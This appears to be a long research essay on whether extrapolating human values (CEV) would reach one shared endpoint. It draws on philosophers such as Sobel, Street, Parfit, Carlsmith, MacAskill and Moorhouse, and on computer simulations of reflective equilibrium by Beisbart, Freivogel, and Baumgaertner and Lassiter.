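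A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* asked whether by "persuade" Yudkowsky meant arguments that would make people act, or arguments that would only make them agree that an act is moral. Someone might sincerely accept that they ought to give away most of their income but never do it. An extrapolation would make them generous only if it tracked what they agreed to rather than what they did. Another commenter expected agreement and action to converge as people became wiser, but admitted that nothing guarantees it.

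Philosophers found a related problem with the fully informed advisers that Brandt and Railton proposed. In the 1990s, David Sobel argued that a person may be unable to hold all the relevant information at once. To compare two lives properly, someone would need to know what each is like from the inside, but some lives can only be experienced by a person who doesn't know about the others. A person who remembers life in a big city can't find out what it is like to grow up Amish and know nothing else. They could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubted that this would leave them with a single trustworthy view of which life was best.

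Connie Rosati added that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A timid person and a bold person would each miss part of what the other enjoys, so an adviser who could appreciate every life would need an unusual and perhaps impossible personality. If the adviser has changed that much, it is unclear why the original person should care what the adviser wants.

CEV can tolerate some error in its estimate of what someone would want, but only if there is a fact about what they would want. If Fred can't take in all the information from one point of view, the designers have to choose which parts he gets and in what order, and Herreshoff's problem returns.

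### Letting people choose how they reflect

The heat commenter suggests, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, that Fred's own wishes might settle these choices. Fred today could certainly rule out many procedures. He might refuse hypnosis, flattery and torture, and ask to hear the best advocate for each side of every question. But he has no opinion about whether argument 4,012 should come before argument 4,013. If these details matter, someone has to decide them. A wiser Fred is the obvious person to ask, but the designers need a procedure for making him wiser before they can find out what he would choose. A LessWrong commenter wanted human values to change only as people's "meta-values" approved, with meta-meta-values settling conflicts among those, and then asked whether there would be another stage after that.

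We can test whether this ever stops. For any procedure $p$, let $T(p)$ be the procedure that Fred would recommend after reflecting by means of $p$. The questions stop if they reach a procedure that recommends itself, so that

$$T(p) = p.$$

In the example of Fred's library and village, the designers can use the library if he would recommend it after either procedure. If he would instead recommend whichever procedure he had gone through, both pass the test. Asking the same question at a higher level wouldn't help, because the Fred from each procedure would give the same answer again. If each procedure led him to recommend the other, he would go back and forth forever and neither would pass.

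Logic alone doesn't favour any of these outcomes. If there were 100 procedures and each led Fred to recommend one of the 100 at random, on average one would lead him to recommend that same procedure, but there would be a 37% chance that none did. Real people's recommendations are not random, and many sensible procedures might lead to the same one, but we would have to study people to find out. Passing the test also doesn't make a procedure good. Fred would recommend a procedure that made him fond of whatever he had just been through.

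In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky accepts a circle of this kind. He sees nothing outside people that could check their moral judgment, so he would have them examine each part of themselves using everything else they currently believe. The process can then start from what Fred prefers today. If he firmly prefers one procedure, the designers can use it without permission from an infinite series of wiser Freds. But this gives a single endpoint only if his preferences settle every detail that affects the result. If he has no preference about some of those details, he might say he would accept the result either way, which lets the designers go ahead but doesn't reduce the number of endpoints.

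One participant in a LessWrong debate about whether any procedure is neutral contrasts morality with chess. Someone unsure about a rule of chess can look it up, but someone unsure whether they care about the suffering of fish can learn everything about fish and still be unsure, because they can describe themselves as a being with preferences in more than one way. Carlsmith draws a similar conclusion about idealized values. If different ways of improving a person give different answers and no fact settles which is right, the person has to decide to some extent what to value, though their improved selves can still advise them.

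The first reply therefore works in part. A person's wishes can rule out many procedures, probably including all the alarming ones. But where those wishes contradict each other or don't cover the choice between the remaining procedures, the same problem recurs in making that choice.

### How much several endpoints might share

If all of Fred's endpoints were nearly the same, he might not care which one he reached. One LessWrong commenter expects extrapolation to point in a fairly consistent direction at first, say for someone twice as smart who thinks for ten times as long with ten times as much information, though it might still have no single limit. The commenter compares this to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small dips at the bottom, so a person would reliably reach the valley but could end up in any of the dips.

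A decade later, another commenter replied to Herreshoff with the example of a thousand copies of Christiano who live comfortably together, discuss what an AI should do, and have it act when a large majority agrees on a plan. The commenter accepts that slightly different versions of this arrangement could end in different basins, but expects a pretty good outcome from almost any of them. A third person, in the debate about neutral procedures, thinks that a good life is a balance between many things and that many different mixtures would be equally worthwhile.

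The remaining differences can be serious even if there are few of them. Suppose 90 of Fred's 100 values are the same at every endpoint. Any two endpoints then share at least 90% of their values, but they could still differ on whether animals matter. Whether endpoints agree can also depend on the situation. Scott Alexander, a writer on psychology and ethics, compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines use the same track as far as West Oakland and then split, so someone who only travels within San Francisco can take any of them. Similarly, Fred might want to be kind to his children at every endpoint, but what he would want to do with a galaxy might depend on which endpoint he reached.

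The person who favours balance replies that people who dislike where every line ends up can stay on the shared track, and that it may be wrong for anyone to have so much power over the world. That preference is reasonable, but Fred would have to keep it as he reflected. A defender of CEV in the same debate treats the number of arbitrary choices as an open empirical question, and guesses that there are few or none for the highest-stakes moral questions. I know of no evidence that would let us estimate the number.

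### What "coherent" covers

People who discuss CEV disagree about whether "coherent" applies to conflicts within one person. The commenter who gave the heat example says that one person simply has an extrapolated volition, and uses "coherent" only for combining the extrapolated volitions of many people. If Fred has inconsistent wishes, extrapolation involves pointing this out to him and asking how he would like to resolve it.

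Another participant replied with an August 2008 comment in which Yudkowsky denied ever having said that extrapolating human morality gives a single outcome. He explained that an AI running on one extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts, and that where there are several attractors it should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them itself. Here he applies "coherent" to a single person. The 2004 definition supports this use, because it also requires little spread or muddle, both of which can occur in one person's volition.

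So the word mostly concerns agreement between people, but Yudkowsky did not limit it to that. The two readings can lead an AI to act differently. Suppose the person who liked heat in their mouth never settles the question. If the extrapolation has to resolve everything, it needs a way to choose an answer, such as the 70% and 30% weights, and the AI cooks according to that answer. If the AI may act only on what the person's endpoints have in common, it can serve hot curry, which suits every version of them except the one who no longer values heat.

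### Whether "right" would refer to anything

Yudkowsky's account of moral language identifies "right" with the morality he would have after hearing all the arguments, as far as that extrapolation is coherent. Wei Dai objected that a typical human's morality might show no coherence when extrapolated, in which case "right" would refer to nothing. He thinks the word should still mean something in such a world, so he concluded that the account must be wrong. He had no replacement to offer, but he argued that any right answer must be at least as good as acting on his present, unextrapolated preferences, and that "nothing" is worse than that.

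The objection is strongest if coherence fails completely. Yudkowsky's phrase "to whatever extent" allows for partial failure, in which "right" would have a definite meaning only where Fred's endpoints agree. Fred could then be correct that murdering Steve is wrong, even if no fact settled whether he ought to care about fish. This would change how moral arguments work, though, because Fred thinks he is trying to find an answer when he argues about fish, and there may not be one.

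In a 2024 discussion, one LessWrong user doubted that extrapolation could fail completely. People already pursue goals, acquire resources and balance conflicting desires, so extrapolation should produce something at least as coherent as they are today. A critic agreed that he himself had preferences, including one for keeping the money in his bank account, but said that a clever enough trader could probably exploit the inconsistencies between them. The first user has a good point about ordinary wishes, but extrapolation can remove wishes as well as organise them. Someone who has built their life around a religious belief may be quite coherent now, but become much less so if they lose the belief. Wei Dai's fallback on present preferences would protect this person, but would also protect Fred's plan to murder Steve, which extrapolation was supposed to correct.

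Vladimir Nesov, who writes about decision theory, gave Wei Dai a different answer. He regards coherence as a rule of thumb for improving a mind, and thinks people should reflect on their ways of reflecting, using whatever judgment they have at the time. He sees nothing wrong with a lack of coherence unless it is a sign of some particular mistake, which they can then correct. Wei Dai replied that Yudkowsky's account gives extrapolation and coherence fixed definitions, which the person cannot revise along the way. He was inclined to agree that people may have to improve themselves as best they can without a precise theory, but said this only describes their current situation and does not explain what "right" means.

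## The arguments over whether people alive today share an endpoint

Even if each person's reflection had a single endpoint, two people could have different ones. Their present disagreements are weak evidence that their endpoints differ, because people would agree on many of the questions that now divide them if they had the same information. Extrapolation is concerned with how much disagreement would remain once everyone knew the facts and had worked through the arguments.

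### Three sources of one dispute

Suppose Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it is permissible. Their disagreement could come from any of three places.

| What they disagree about | Example | What more reflection would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Bob thinks a fetus is aware of its surroundings at twelve weeks, and Sally thinks it isn't | End the dispute once both know the answer |
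| How to apply values they share | Both think it is wrong to kill a person, but one of them has missed an argument about what makes something a person | End the dispute once both have thought the argument through |
| Where reflection would end | Knowing everything relevant, Bob would care about every living human organism and Sally only about beings with experiences | Leave the dispute in place |

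Bob and Sally are in different basins only if reflection would lead them to different endpoints. If they disagree just about facts, or about how to apply values they share, they are in the same basin and have more reflecting to do.

Suppose Sally shows Bob good evidence that a twelve-week fetus is aware of nothing, and he still objects to abortion. He may have another factual belief, such as that the fetus has a soul. He may not have heard the best argument about personhood. Or he may be someone who would object even after hearing everything. It is hard for others to tell which is true, because Bob says the same thing in every case. Each failed attempt to persuade him rules out one explanation, but there is always another fact or argument that Sally hasn't tried.

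Agreement can mislead in the same way. Bob and Sally might both oppose an abortion in the eighth month, Sally because the fetus could feel pain and Bob because it is alive. If the fetus were given an anaesthetic, Sally would no longer object, but Bob still would.

Reflection can also turn a disagreement about how to apply a shared value into a difference in endpoints. This would happen if Bob and Sally each gave up a confused idea of what a person is and chose different ideas to replace it.

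### Reasons to expect agreement

The case for a shared endpoint often starts from biology. Suppose a complex mental mechanism needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. If people inherit the genes independently, only one person in 1,024 has the full set, so the mechanism would rarely work and natural selection could not favour it. Complex adaptations must therefore depend mostly on genes that nearly everyone has. Yudkowsky uses this kind of reasoning to argue that humans share a psychology, including the emotions behind their moral judgments.

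People have much more in common with each other than with an arbitrary AI, but the machinery they share can produce different results. Everyone is born able to learn a language, yet there are thousands of languages. Loyalty may be universal too, but Bob is loyal to his family and Sally to hers.

A LessWrong commenter imagines giving our knowledge and standard of living to a culture that practises torture and human sacrifice. The commenter expects that culture's morality to drift toward ours without outside pressure, and ours not to drift toward theirs. If this happened reliably, it would be good evidence that the two cultures share an endpoint and that ours is closer to it. But the commenter calls this an empirical question, and wealth might also explain the drift. Rich people have less reason to sacrifice others for rain, whatever they would value after long reflection.

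Yudkowsky's best-known argument on this subject came in a 2008 exchange with a commenter called Roko, who wanted to extrapolate only people with a philosophical outlook fairly similar to his own, perhaps a thousand to a million of them. Yudkowsky replied that the plan for building a benevolent AI should be one that would have turned out well if Archimedes of Syracuse had carried it out. Archimedes, whose city Rome was attacking, might have thought that humanity's fate depended on whether the extrapolated volition of Syracuse or of Rome came to rule the world, because of the important philosophical differences between them. Yudkowsky asks whether his readers can remember any of those differences without looking them up.

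This works well as a warning to Roko. People overrate the disputes of their own time, and someone who excludes his opponents from the extrapolation will probably do so for reasons that look silly later. It is weaker as evidence that everyone shares an endpoint. The differences between Syracuse and Rome look small partly because we have forgotten them, and forgetting a dispute doesn't show that reflection would have settled it. Both cities also kept slaves, so a modern reader notices the moral distance between Archimedes and us more than the distance between the two cities. Another commenter asked Yudkowsky what "wiser" could mean in his argument if there is no morality outside the computations in people's heads. Someone who thinks people have different endpoints could answer that each person gets wiser by moving toward their own.

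Psychopaths seem the hardest case for anyone who expects agreement. Yudkowsky imagines a pill that would turn a psychopath into someone who isn't one. If a fully informed psychopath would take it, Yudkowsky says, he still shares a moral frame of reference with the rest of us, and we can have a real disagreement with him. Yudkowsky would take a similar pill himself if he learned that brain damage had weakened his ability to care about other people. He allows that some psychopaths might refuse whatever anyone told them. But he thinks it is extreme to say that two humans have nothing to argue about and are just different optimization processes, and he would reserve that claim for paperclip-making AIs.

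The pill makes clear what it would mean for two very different people to be in the same basin. But nobody can run the test, and a psychopath could pass it for the wrong reason. He might take the pill to stay out of prison, which would show that he expected empathy to be useful to him. The requirement that he be "fully informed" is also a problem, because he may have to care about someone to know what caring is like, and then he would already have empathy before taking the pill.

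People who aren't psychopaths might also have different endpoints. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion pointed to people with ordinary brains who strongly want revenge or believe in strict rules of purity, and was not very confident that these desires and beliefs would give way to more widely shared ones.

### Parfit's mountain

Some philosophers hope that rival moral theories converge. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that three theories most philosophers treat as rivals support the same principles in their best versions. Kant's ethics favors principles that everyone could will to be universal, contractualism favors those that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialism favors those that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. Parfit compared the theories' defenders to people climbing one mountain from different sides.

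Parfit also predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if everyone knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and was free of distorting influences. He needed something like this to be true because he thought that there are moral truths and that people can recognise them, a position that would be hard to defend if well-informed, careful people still reached deeply conflicting views.

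Combining the three theories does little to show that people's values would converge, because Parfit revised each theory before comparing them and most people's values don't come from any of them. His prediction about people is closer to what an extrapolation needs, but it depends heavily on which influences count as distorting. Bob might say that Sally's secular education distorted her beliefs, while Sally might say the same of Bob's church. If they need to agree about that before their other beliefs become similar, the prediction assumes some of the convergence it was meant to establish.

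A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* is optimistic for a different reason, predicting that extrapolating the commenter's brain alone would give the same ultimate answers as extrapolating everyone's. The commenter argues that, on reflection, they would probably want to consult everybody else and could do so. They add that the universe has far more resources than one person's selfish desires could use up, which leaves the rest for the welfare of others.

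Wanting to consult everyone is a kind of convergence on a procedure. If extrapolating each person's values led to the same joint decision process, it wouldn't matter whose brain the designers started from, even if people wanted different things. But this requires everyone to be as willing to share the decision as the commenter is. Someone who believed the unfaithful should have no say would hand the decision to a smaller group, or to nobody.

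The case for convergence therefore has several suggestive parts but no proof, and even Yudkowsky denied claiming a single outcome. Luke Muehlhauser, who had read Yudkowsky's posts on ethics closely, later wrote that they showed how something like an objective morality could exist in a purely physical universe. He thought its actual existence depended on a strong convergence of values, and he couldn't find the argument for that convergence. Others directed him to the posts on shared psychology. One participant replied that some of the posts show only that rational agents in general need not converge, and don't address whether humans do.

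### Small differences pursued to extremes

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith uses Yudkowsky's warnings about AI to argue against convergence. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI with slightly wrong values would probably create a future with almost no value. For example, if the AI's values left out boredom, it might replay a single excellent experience forever. If they left out contact with reality, it might put everyone in a machine that fed them pleasant illusions.

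This reasoning is a version of Goodhart's law, which concerns what happens when people optimize strongly for an imperfect measure of what they want. Two sets of values may rank ordinary options similarly. But a very powerful system searches a far larger range of options for the one that scores highest by its own values. In that larger range, the two rankings may differ greatly, and the top option in one could be no better than a random choice by the other.

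This reasoning isn't specific to AI, so Carlsmith asks how many humans it also applies to. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or with life in an experience machine. If they still would be after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard they are about as bad as a paperclip-maker. Utilitarians also differ among themselves, since classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They read the same books and support many of the same charities, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians would empty it of life.

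Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares also describe how an AI's values could go astray. Soares expects the first artificial minds to be messy collections of parts, whose behaviour will depend on exactly how they resolve their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct a mind's false beliefs but not its choice of goals, and that many different sets of goals are stable under reflection. Carlsmith observes that people are messy collections of parts too, and asks what stops their reflection from leading them astray in the same way.

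People could still converge because they resemble each other much more than they resemble an AI. Carlsmith accepts that people have bodies, genes, ways of thinking and upbringings in common, but he calls the claim that this is enough for them to converge "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He also mentions a more ordinary obstacle, which is that much of what people want is for themselves and those close to them. Bob wants Bob to flourish and Sally wants Sally to flourish, so they would want different things even if they had identical minds.

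If every small difference in values were disastrous, nobody could trust anyone else with the future. They couldn't trust themselves either, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values a little. Carlsmith lays out this argument but doesn't endorse it. He expects that many people would do far better than a paperclip-maker, even if they controlled the future. His argument seems strongest as a demand for consistency. Anyone who believes that tiny errors in an AI's values would ruin everything needs to explain why the differences between people are harmless. But the conclusion that people couldn't trust even themselves is absurd, which also counts against the premise that tiny differences usually ruin everything.

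### Different endpoints that cost little

Carlsmith has since separated two ideas that this argument treats as one, though either can be true without the other. *Non-convergent reflection* means that people who start with slightly different psychologies end up, after reflection, with at least somewhat different values. *Value fragility* means that when two sets of values differ slightly, a future optimized very hard for one will be quite low in value by the standards of the other.

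Suppose that after complete reflection, Bob and Sally care about two things, music and sport. Let $s$ be the share of the world's resources that goes to music, with the rest going to sport. They value the result as

$$V_{\text{Sally}} = s + 0.9\,(1 - s), \qquad V_{\text{Bob}} = 0.9\,s + (1 - s).$$

Sally's ideal future is all music and Bob's is all sport, so they have different endpoints and would run the world in completely different ways. But when Sally gets everything she wants, Bob still gets 0.9 out of a possible 1. Their values are therefore not fragile, even though reflection failed to make them converge.

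In the opposite case, everyone alive today would come to value one exact kind of bliss and see nothing good in any other. Human values would then be extremely fragile, because an AI that got one detail of the bliss wrong would create a worthless future. But a person who had finished reflecting would not make that mistake, because everyone would have come to value the same bliss.

In the worst case, Bob's reflection leads him to value only one exact kind of bliss and Sally's leads her to value only a slightly different kind, so each one's ideal future is worth nothing to the other. Carlsmith raises this possibility for classical utilitarians who disagree about what perfect pleasure consists of.

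The examples differ in how quickly value falls as a future moves away from someone's ideal. It falls gradually in the music and sport example but drops to zero at once in the bliss example. Most everyday values seem closer to the music and sport example. Someone who loves a particular village doesn't think it would be worthless with one more tree. But we only know this about changes people can imagine, and the argument from Goodhart's law is about futures they can't imagine.

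Whether people's values conflict in practice also depends on how far anyone pursues them. Average and total utilitarians, for example, would agree about most of a town council's decisions. They would disagree only if someone had the power to decide how many people should ever exist.

### Caligula without a mistake

The philosopher Sharon Street imagines an *ideally coherent Caligula*, who is harder to argue with than a psychopath. He values torturing people for fun, and this fits with everything else he believes and wants. He has no false beliefs or hidden conflicts for further reflection to correct, so he is already at an endpoint.

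Philosophers disagree about him, and *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a series of blog posts on Street's work, sets out three views. Kantians think he can't exist, because any being who acts for reasons is already committed to some values, such as respect for others. Humeans, including Street, think he could exist and would then have a reason to torture. Moral realists, who believe some things are right or wrong regardless of anyone's attitudes, agree that he could exist but say he would be acting wrongly.

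If the Kantians are right, every reasoner would reach the same minimum of morality, and Caligula's reasoning must contain an error even though it seems coherent. On the other two views, information and consistency are not enough to bring every possible mind to the same values.

This does not yet show that *people* have different endpoints. Street's first reply to readers who find her view repugnant is that actual humans are very unlikely to meet the conditions. A real emperor who enjoyed torture would also have friends he didn't want hurt, false beliefs about his victims and memories of being afraid, and reflecting on these could change his values. Street also thinks that how much people's reasons have in common depends on a shared human nature and on their circumstances. So a Humean can expect wide agreement among people, as long as they are alike in the relevant ways. The Caligula example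 shows that this agreement would have to come from their likeness, because reason alone would not produce it.

Street adds that the rest of us need not share Caligula's reasons. We could condemn him and would be entitled to stop him. If some living person resembled him after reflection, an AI looking for what everyone agrees on would have to decide what to do about the person who disagrees.

### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

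If there is a moral truth, people who reason well might all reach the same answer, but they might not all be motivated to act on it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines whether most people with power, advised by very capable AI, would both come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to promote it. The motivation in question is to do good, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she believes that this is best. She has this motivation if she would switch after learning that something else was better. If she would carry on, she cares about helping the poor in particular.

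People today agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is weak evidence that they share an endpoint. These goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different aims want them. One person may think that only pleasure matters in the end and another that what matters is getting what you want, and both will support the same hospital. Once everyone is healthy, the first might prefer a state of undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any wishes, which the second would find empty.

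Some present agreement may also be conformity. In 1890, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Agreement that began this way could become sincere and still be weak evidence of where reflection would have led.

Moral progress is another common reason to hope that people share an endpoint. Attitudes to slavery, democracy and women have changed in a similar direction in many countries. The essay argues that history might have gone differently if, say, another country had industrialised first, and that anyone shaped by modern values will see a trend toward those values as progress. Even a real trend might stop, since many past reforms happened because mistreated groups protested, and some mistreated groups, such as chickens, cannot protest.

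People also haven't reflected very much yet. The essay compares them to walkers who set out from one spot. If two walkers' directions differ by five degrees, they are less than a metre apart after ten metres but nearly nine miles apart after a hundred miles. So the closeness of people's values now doesn't show that they will stay close.

The comparison holds only if nothing steers the walkers. They separate on flat ground, but in a valley that slopes down to a single lake, they would end up at the lake together even if they had set out in opposite directions. The two sides disagree about whether human values are more like the flat ground or the valley. The comparison shows that present closeness is poor evidence for convergence, without giving any reason to think values will diverge.

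The main argument of *Convergence and Compromise* considers what would happen if moral realism is correct and what would happen if it isn't. If it is correct, people have something to converge on, and the essay predicts that their beliefs will agree more. But the truth would probably strike most people as strange or even alien, and they might not act on it. If believing that something is right necessarily gives a person some motivation to do it, people who suspect that acting on the truth would require sacrifices have a reason not to find out what it is. If belief doesn't motivate by itself, they could all learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

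One reader of *Objectivity and Truth* goes further and would conclude that anyone who said the ideal morality consists of counting blades of grass was talking about something other than morality.

Street also argues against realism that if moral truth is completely independent of us, we are probably among the unlucky ones who can't recognise it, like Caligula or someone whose coherent life is devoted to counting grass. *Moral lottery* (2011) quotes this objection and replies that it treats moral systems like lottery tickets, each equally likely to win. We know that lottery tickets have equal chances because we know how a lottery works, but we have no such reason to think Caligula's values are as likely to be true as our own. This is a fair reply to Street's claim about probability, but it doesn't help much with convergence, because a coherent Caligula could also decline to give equal odds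 and start out confident in his own system.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if there is no independent moral truth, people would resist morality less but also agree on it less. Each person's morality would depend on what they would want after the kind of reflection they prefer, so it would be closer to what already motivates them. But people would face many choices, and nothing would force them to choose alike. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds nobody has had yet, and on what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, for instance on how far to trust an intuition that conflicts with a simple theory. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare hoping that shared human preferences would settle all this to hoping that two people would pick the same needle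 out of an astronomical haystack.

This argument is convincing against exact agreement, which is what the essay needs to rule out. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue elsewhere that only a narrow range of futures would capture most of the achievable value, so on their view two people who agree about nearly everything could still each see the other's ideal future as a great loss. Without that premise, which is close to value fragility, their argument allows for a great deal of agreement. An antirealist can also expect agreement wherever human nature is specific enough. For example, thirsty people can agree that they want water whether or not there is a moral truth about it.

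Advanced AI could move people toward a shared endpoint or toward different ones. It could clear up factual disputes and point out errors that people would recognise as soon as they saw them. But people might choose advisers who already share their outlook, as politicians do. Some might alter their own minds, and people who started out alike could then become very different. People might also refuse to accept the conclusions they would reach through reflection. In the essay's example, someone buying a birthday present for their partner suspects that, after years of ethical reflection, they would no longer think their partner's interests deserved special weight. Most people would still buy the present.

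### Agreement for a while

The strongest premise for convergence is that many moral disputes rest on false beliefs and bad reasoning, which people would want to correct, and the weakest is that shared psychology would settle the remaining disputes. Against convergence, there is a strong argument that extrapolation would leave some choices unsettled, at least on questions far from ordinary experience. It is much less certain that a small difference in those choices would make one person's ideal future worthless to another.

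The better-supported premises are compatible, and together they suggest that reflection leads people to agree on many familiar questions but not on what to do with vast resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two moral views as lists of improvements in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, and stay the same for a long time after that. Eventually the shared items run out, and the next step toward one view's ideal future rules out the other's.

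*Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who think a great future must stay recognisably human and others who think it must be radically different, perhaps with successors unlike us in charge. Both groups want to prevent an obvious catastrophe from AI, but they might disagree profoundly about what should come next.

How much the later disagreement matters to people depends on what they want resources for. Suppose the two sides agree about everything on Earth, and Earth is a billionth of what humanity could eventually use. If Sally gets 99% of what she wants from a safe and flourishing Earth, she would hardly mind losing the argument about the rest. If she values each additional star as much as the last, almost everything she cares about depends on the part they disagree about. People might differ in this respect too, and someone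 who is easily satisfied would find it much easier to accept the intermediate answer.

Some lasting disagreements might also concern ordinary life. Bob and Sally's dispute is about what happens in a hospital, and it could continue even if they both knew every fact and had heard every argument. Disputes about eating animals could continue in the same way. We can't learn how many of these disagreements there are through philosophical argument, so we would have to look at how people's views change when they learn more and talk to each other.

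## What evidence bears on whether reflection brings people together

Nobody has followed a person's reflection until nothing more would change their mind, so the evidence is indirect. Computer simulations can run simplified reflection to its end, but with invented values. Experiments use real people, but only for a few minutes. Surveys of values go back forty years, but they don't separate views people have reflected on from views they haven't.

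### Reflection as a calculation

Reflective equilibrium is Rawls's method of adjusting judgments and principles until they agree. Descriptions of it are usually vague about which to adjust and when, but *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) gives rules exact enough for a computer to follow.

The model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic and a set of valid arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept. A person can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but they may have no view on some sentences, and their commitments may conflict in less obvious ways. A *theory* is a set of principles taken from the same list. It must be fully consistent, and its content is everything that follows from its principles.

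Each combination of commitments and theory gets three scores. *Account* measures how closely the commitments match the theory's content. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply it, and also if the theory implies something the person hasn't accepted. *Systematicity* is high when a few principles imply a lot. *Faithfulness* is high when the person has kept the commitments they began with, and adding new ones doesn't lower it. The overall score is a weighted sum,

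$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F,$$

where $A$, $S$ and $F$ are the three scores and the weights add up to 1.

The simulated person picks the theory that gives the highest $Z$ with their present commitments, then keeps that theory and picks the commitments that give the highest $Z$. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything. Because $Z$ never falls and there are only finitely many combinations, the process always stops. We therefore can't use the model to learn whether real reflection would cycle or drift, since its rules exclude both.

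One example in the paper uses seven sentences with no subject matter, so we will supply some. Two of them are rival principles. The first is that a being matters morally if and only if it can feel, and that pain is always bad. The second is that a being matters morally if and only if it is a living human, and that ending a human life is always bad. The other five are the judgments below. We assume that fish and newborns can feel and that early embryos can't. Fred starts out accepting all five judgments and neither principle.

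| Judgment | Fred at the start | Endpoint based on feeling | Endpoint based on human life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pain is always bad | Accepts | Accepts | No view |
| Fish matter | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Newborns matter | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Early embryos matter | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Ending a human life is always bad | Accepts | No view | Accepts |

With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, both endpoints have the same $Z$ and Fred can reach either, though they agree only about newborns. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, he first adopts the principle about human life and keeps the badness of pain as a second principle. To fit this theory, he gives up his concern for fish. One principle is simpler than two, so he then drops the one about pain, and after that the judgment that pain is bad, because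 nothing in his theory supports it any more. The program chose his first principle at random and could equally well have chosen the one about feeling.

The tie depends on exactly where Fred starts. If he had begun by denying that early embryos matter, only the endpoint based on feeling would have scored highest.

### How often simulated people agree

Freivogel (2023) studied how common such splits are in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, using 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences. For each set, two simulated people started from different random commitments. Freivogel counted only the cases that reached a full equilibrium, in which $Z$ is as high as possible and the commitments match the theory's content exactly. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to one.

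Of those 13,621 starting points, 10,440 (77%) led to a single equilibrium. The rest led to several, even though the arguments, weights and starting commitments were all fixed. In 2,444 pairs, both members had a single equilibrium, and they shared it in 648 of those pairs (27%).

Two people who don't fully agree may still hold views that can be combined without contradiction. The share of pairs compatible in this sense rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Two sets of commitments count as incompatible if either contradicts itself, so part of the increase will have come just from people resolving their own inconsistencies. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible. Average sentence-by-sentence agreement between two people rose from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

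Freivogel thinks that systematicity produces much of the agreement. When it had a weight of 0.55, the share of compatible pairs rose from 18% to 57%. When it had a weight of 0.10, the share rose only from 13% to 23%, and average sentence-by-sentence agreement hardly changed. The second setting also gave much more weight to faithfulness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of systematicity. The explanation is still plausible, because there are few simple theories, and people who insist on one have fewer positions they could reach. People who would rather keep many untidy values than adopt a single principle would be less likely to converge for this reason.

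A second set of simulations comes closer to mapping basins. For each of 30 random sets of arguments, Freivogel tried all 2,186 starting positions that avoid flat contradiction. In a typical set, about 870 of these reached a full equilibrium, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them, so reflection removed most of the variety. In all 30 sets, however, each of the seven sentences was accepted at some endpoints and rejected at others, so no judgment was common to every endpoint, although some endpoints could still share several.

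Most of those starting positions are combinations of views that nobody has ever held, and real people start much closer together. In the simulations, more similar starting commitments tended to lead to more similar final ones. Only 8 of the 30,879 starting positions left everything open, each leading to a group of endpoints in which every sentence was accepted by some and its negation by others.

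These results show that consistency and simplicity can bring people closer together without leading them all to the same view. The percentages are weak evidence about humans, because they depend on random arguments about seven sentences. Freivogel mentions a real application of reflective equilibrium to a precautionary principle, which would need over a hundred sentences, and expects that many more ties could arise at that size.

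### Meeting cases one at a time

The people in this model can see every relevant sentence from the beginning, but real people keep running into cases they hadn't thought of and have to decide what to do about each one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated this process in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023). They represent a case as a string of yes-or-no answers, and a rule as a central case and a limit on how much other cases can differ from it.

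Suppose we describe a being by whether it can feel pain, has memories, can plan, and is human, answering Y or N in that order. Two people start with the rule that a being matters if it differs in at most one answer from a clever animal, YYYN. They then consider a human who can't feel pain, NYYY, and both have the intuition that this person matters. Their rule excludes this person, who differs from the clever animal in two answers. Each can fix the rule by changing one answer in its central case, but one changes the case to NYYN and the other changes it to YYYY. Both rules now include the human. However, a robot that remembers and plans but can't feel pain, NYYN, matters under the first rule and not under the second.

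Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten people who never communicated. When an intuition clashed with a person's rule, their options included changing the limit, ignoring the intuition, or postponing the case. Groups whose members started with different rules usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Groups that started with the same rule still often diverged, and more so when members had more intuitions, because each clash gave them another chance to diverge. Groups came close to a single equilibrium when members shared a starting rule, a way of resolving clashes, a view of which features were most important, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases.

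This test is strict because two people who disagree about only a few unusual cases count as having different equilibria. With five questions per case, there are 128 possible equilibria, excluding those that accept everything or nothing.

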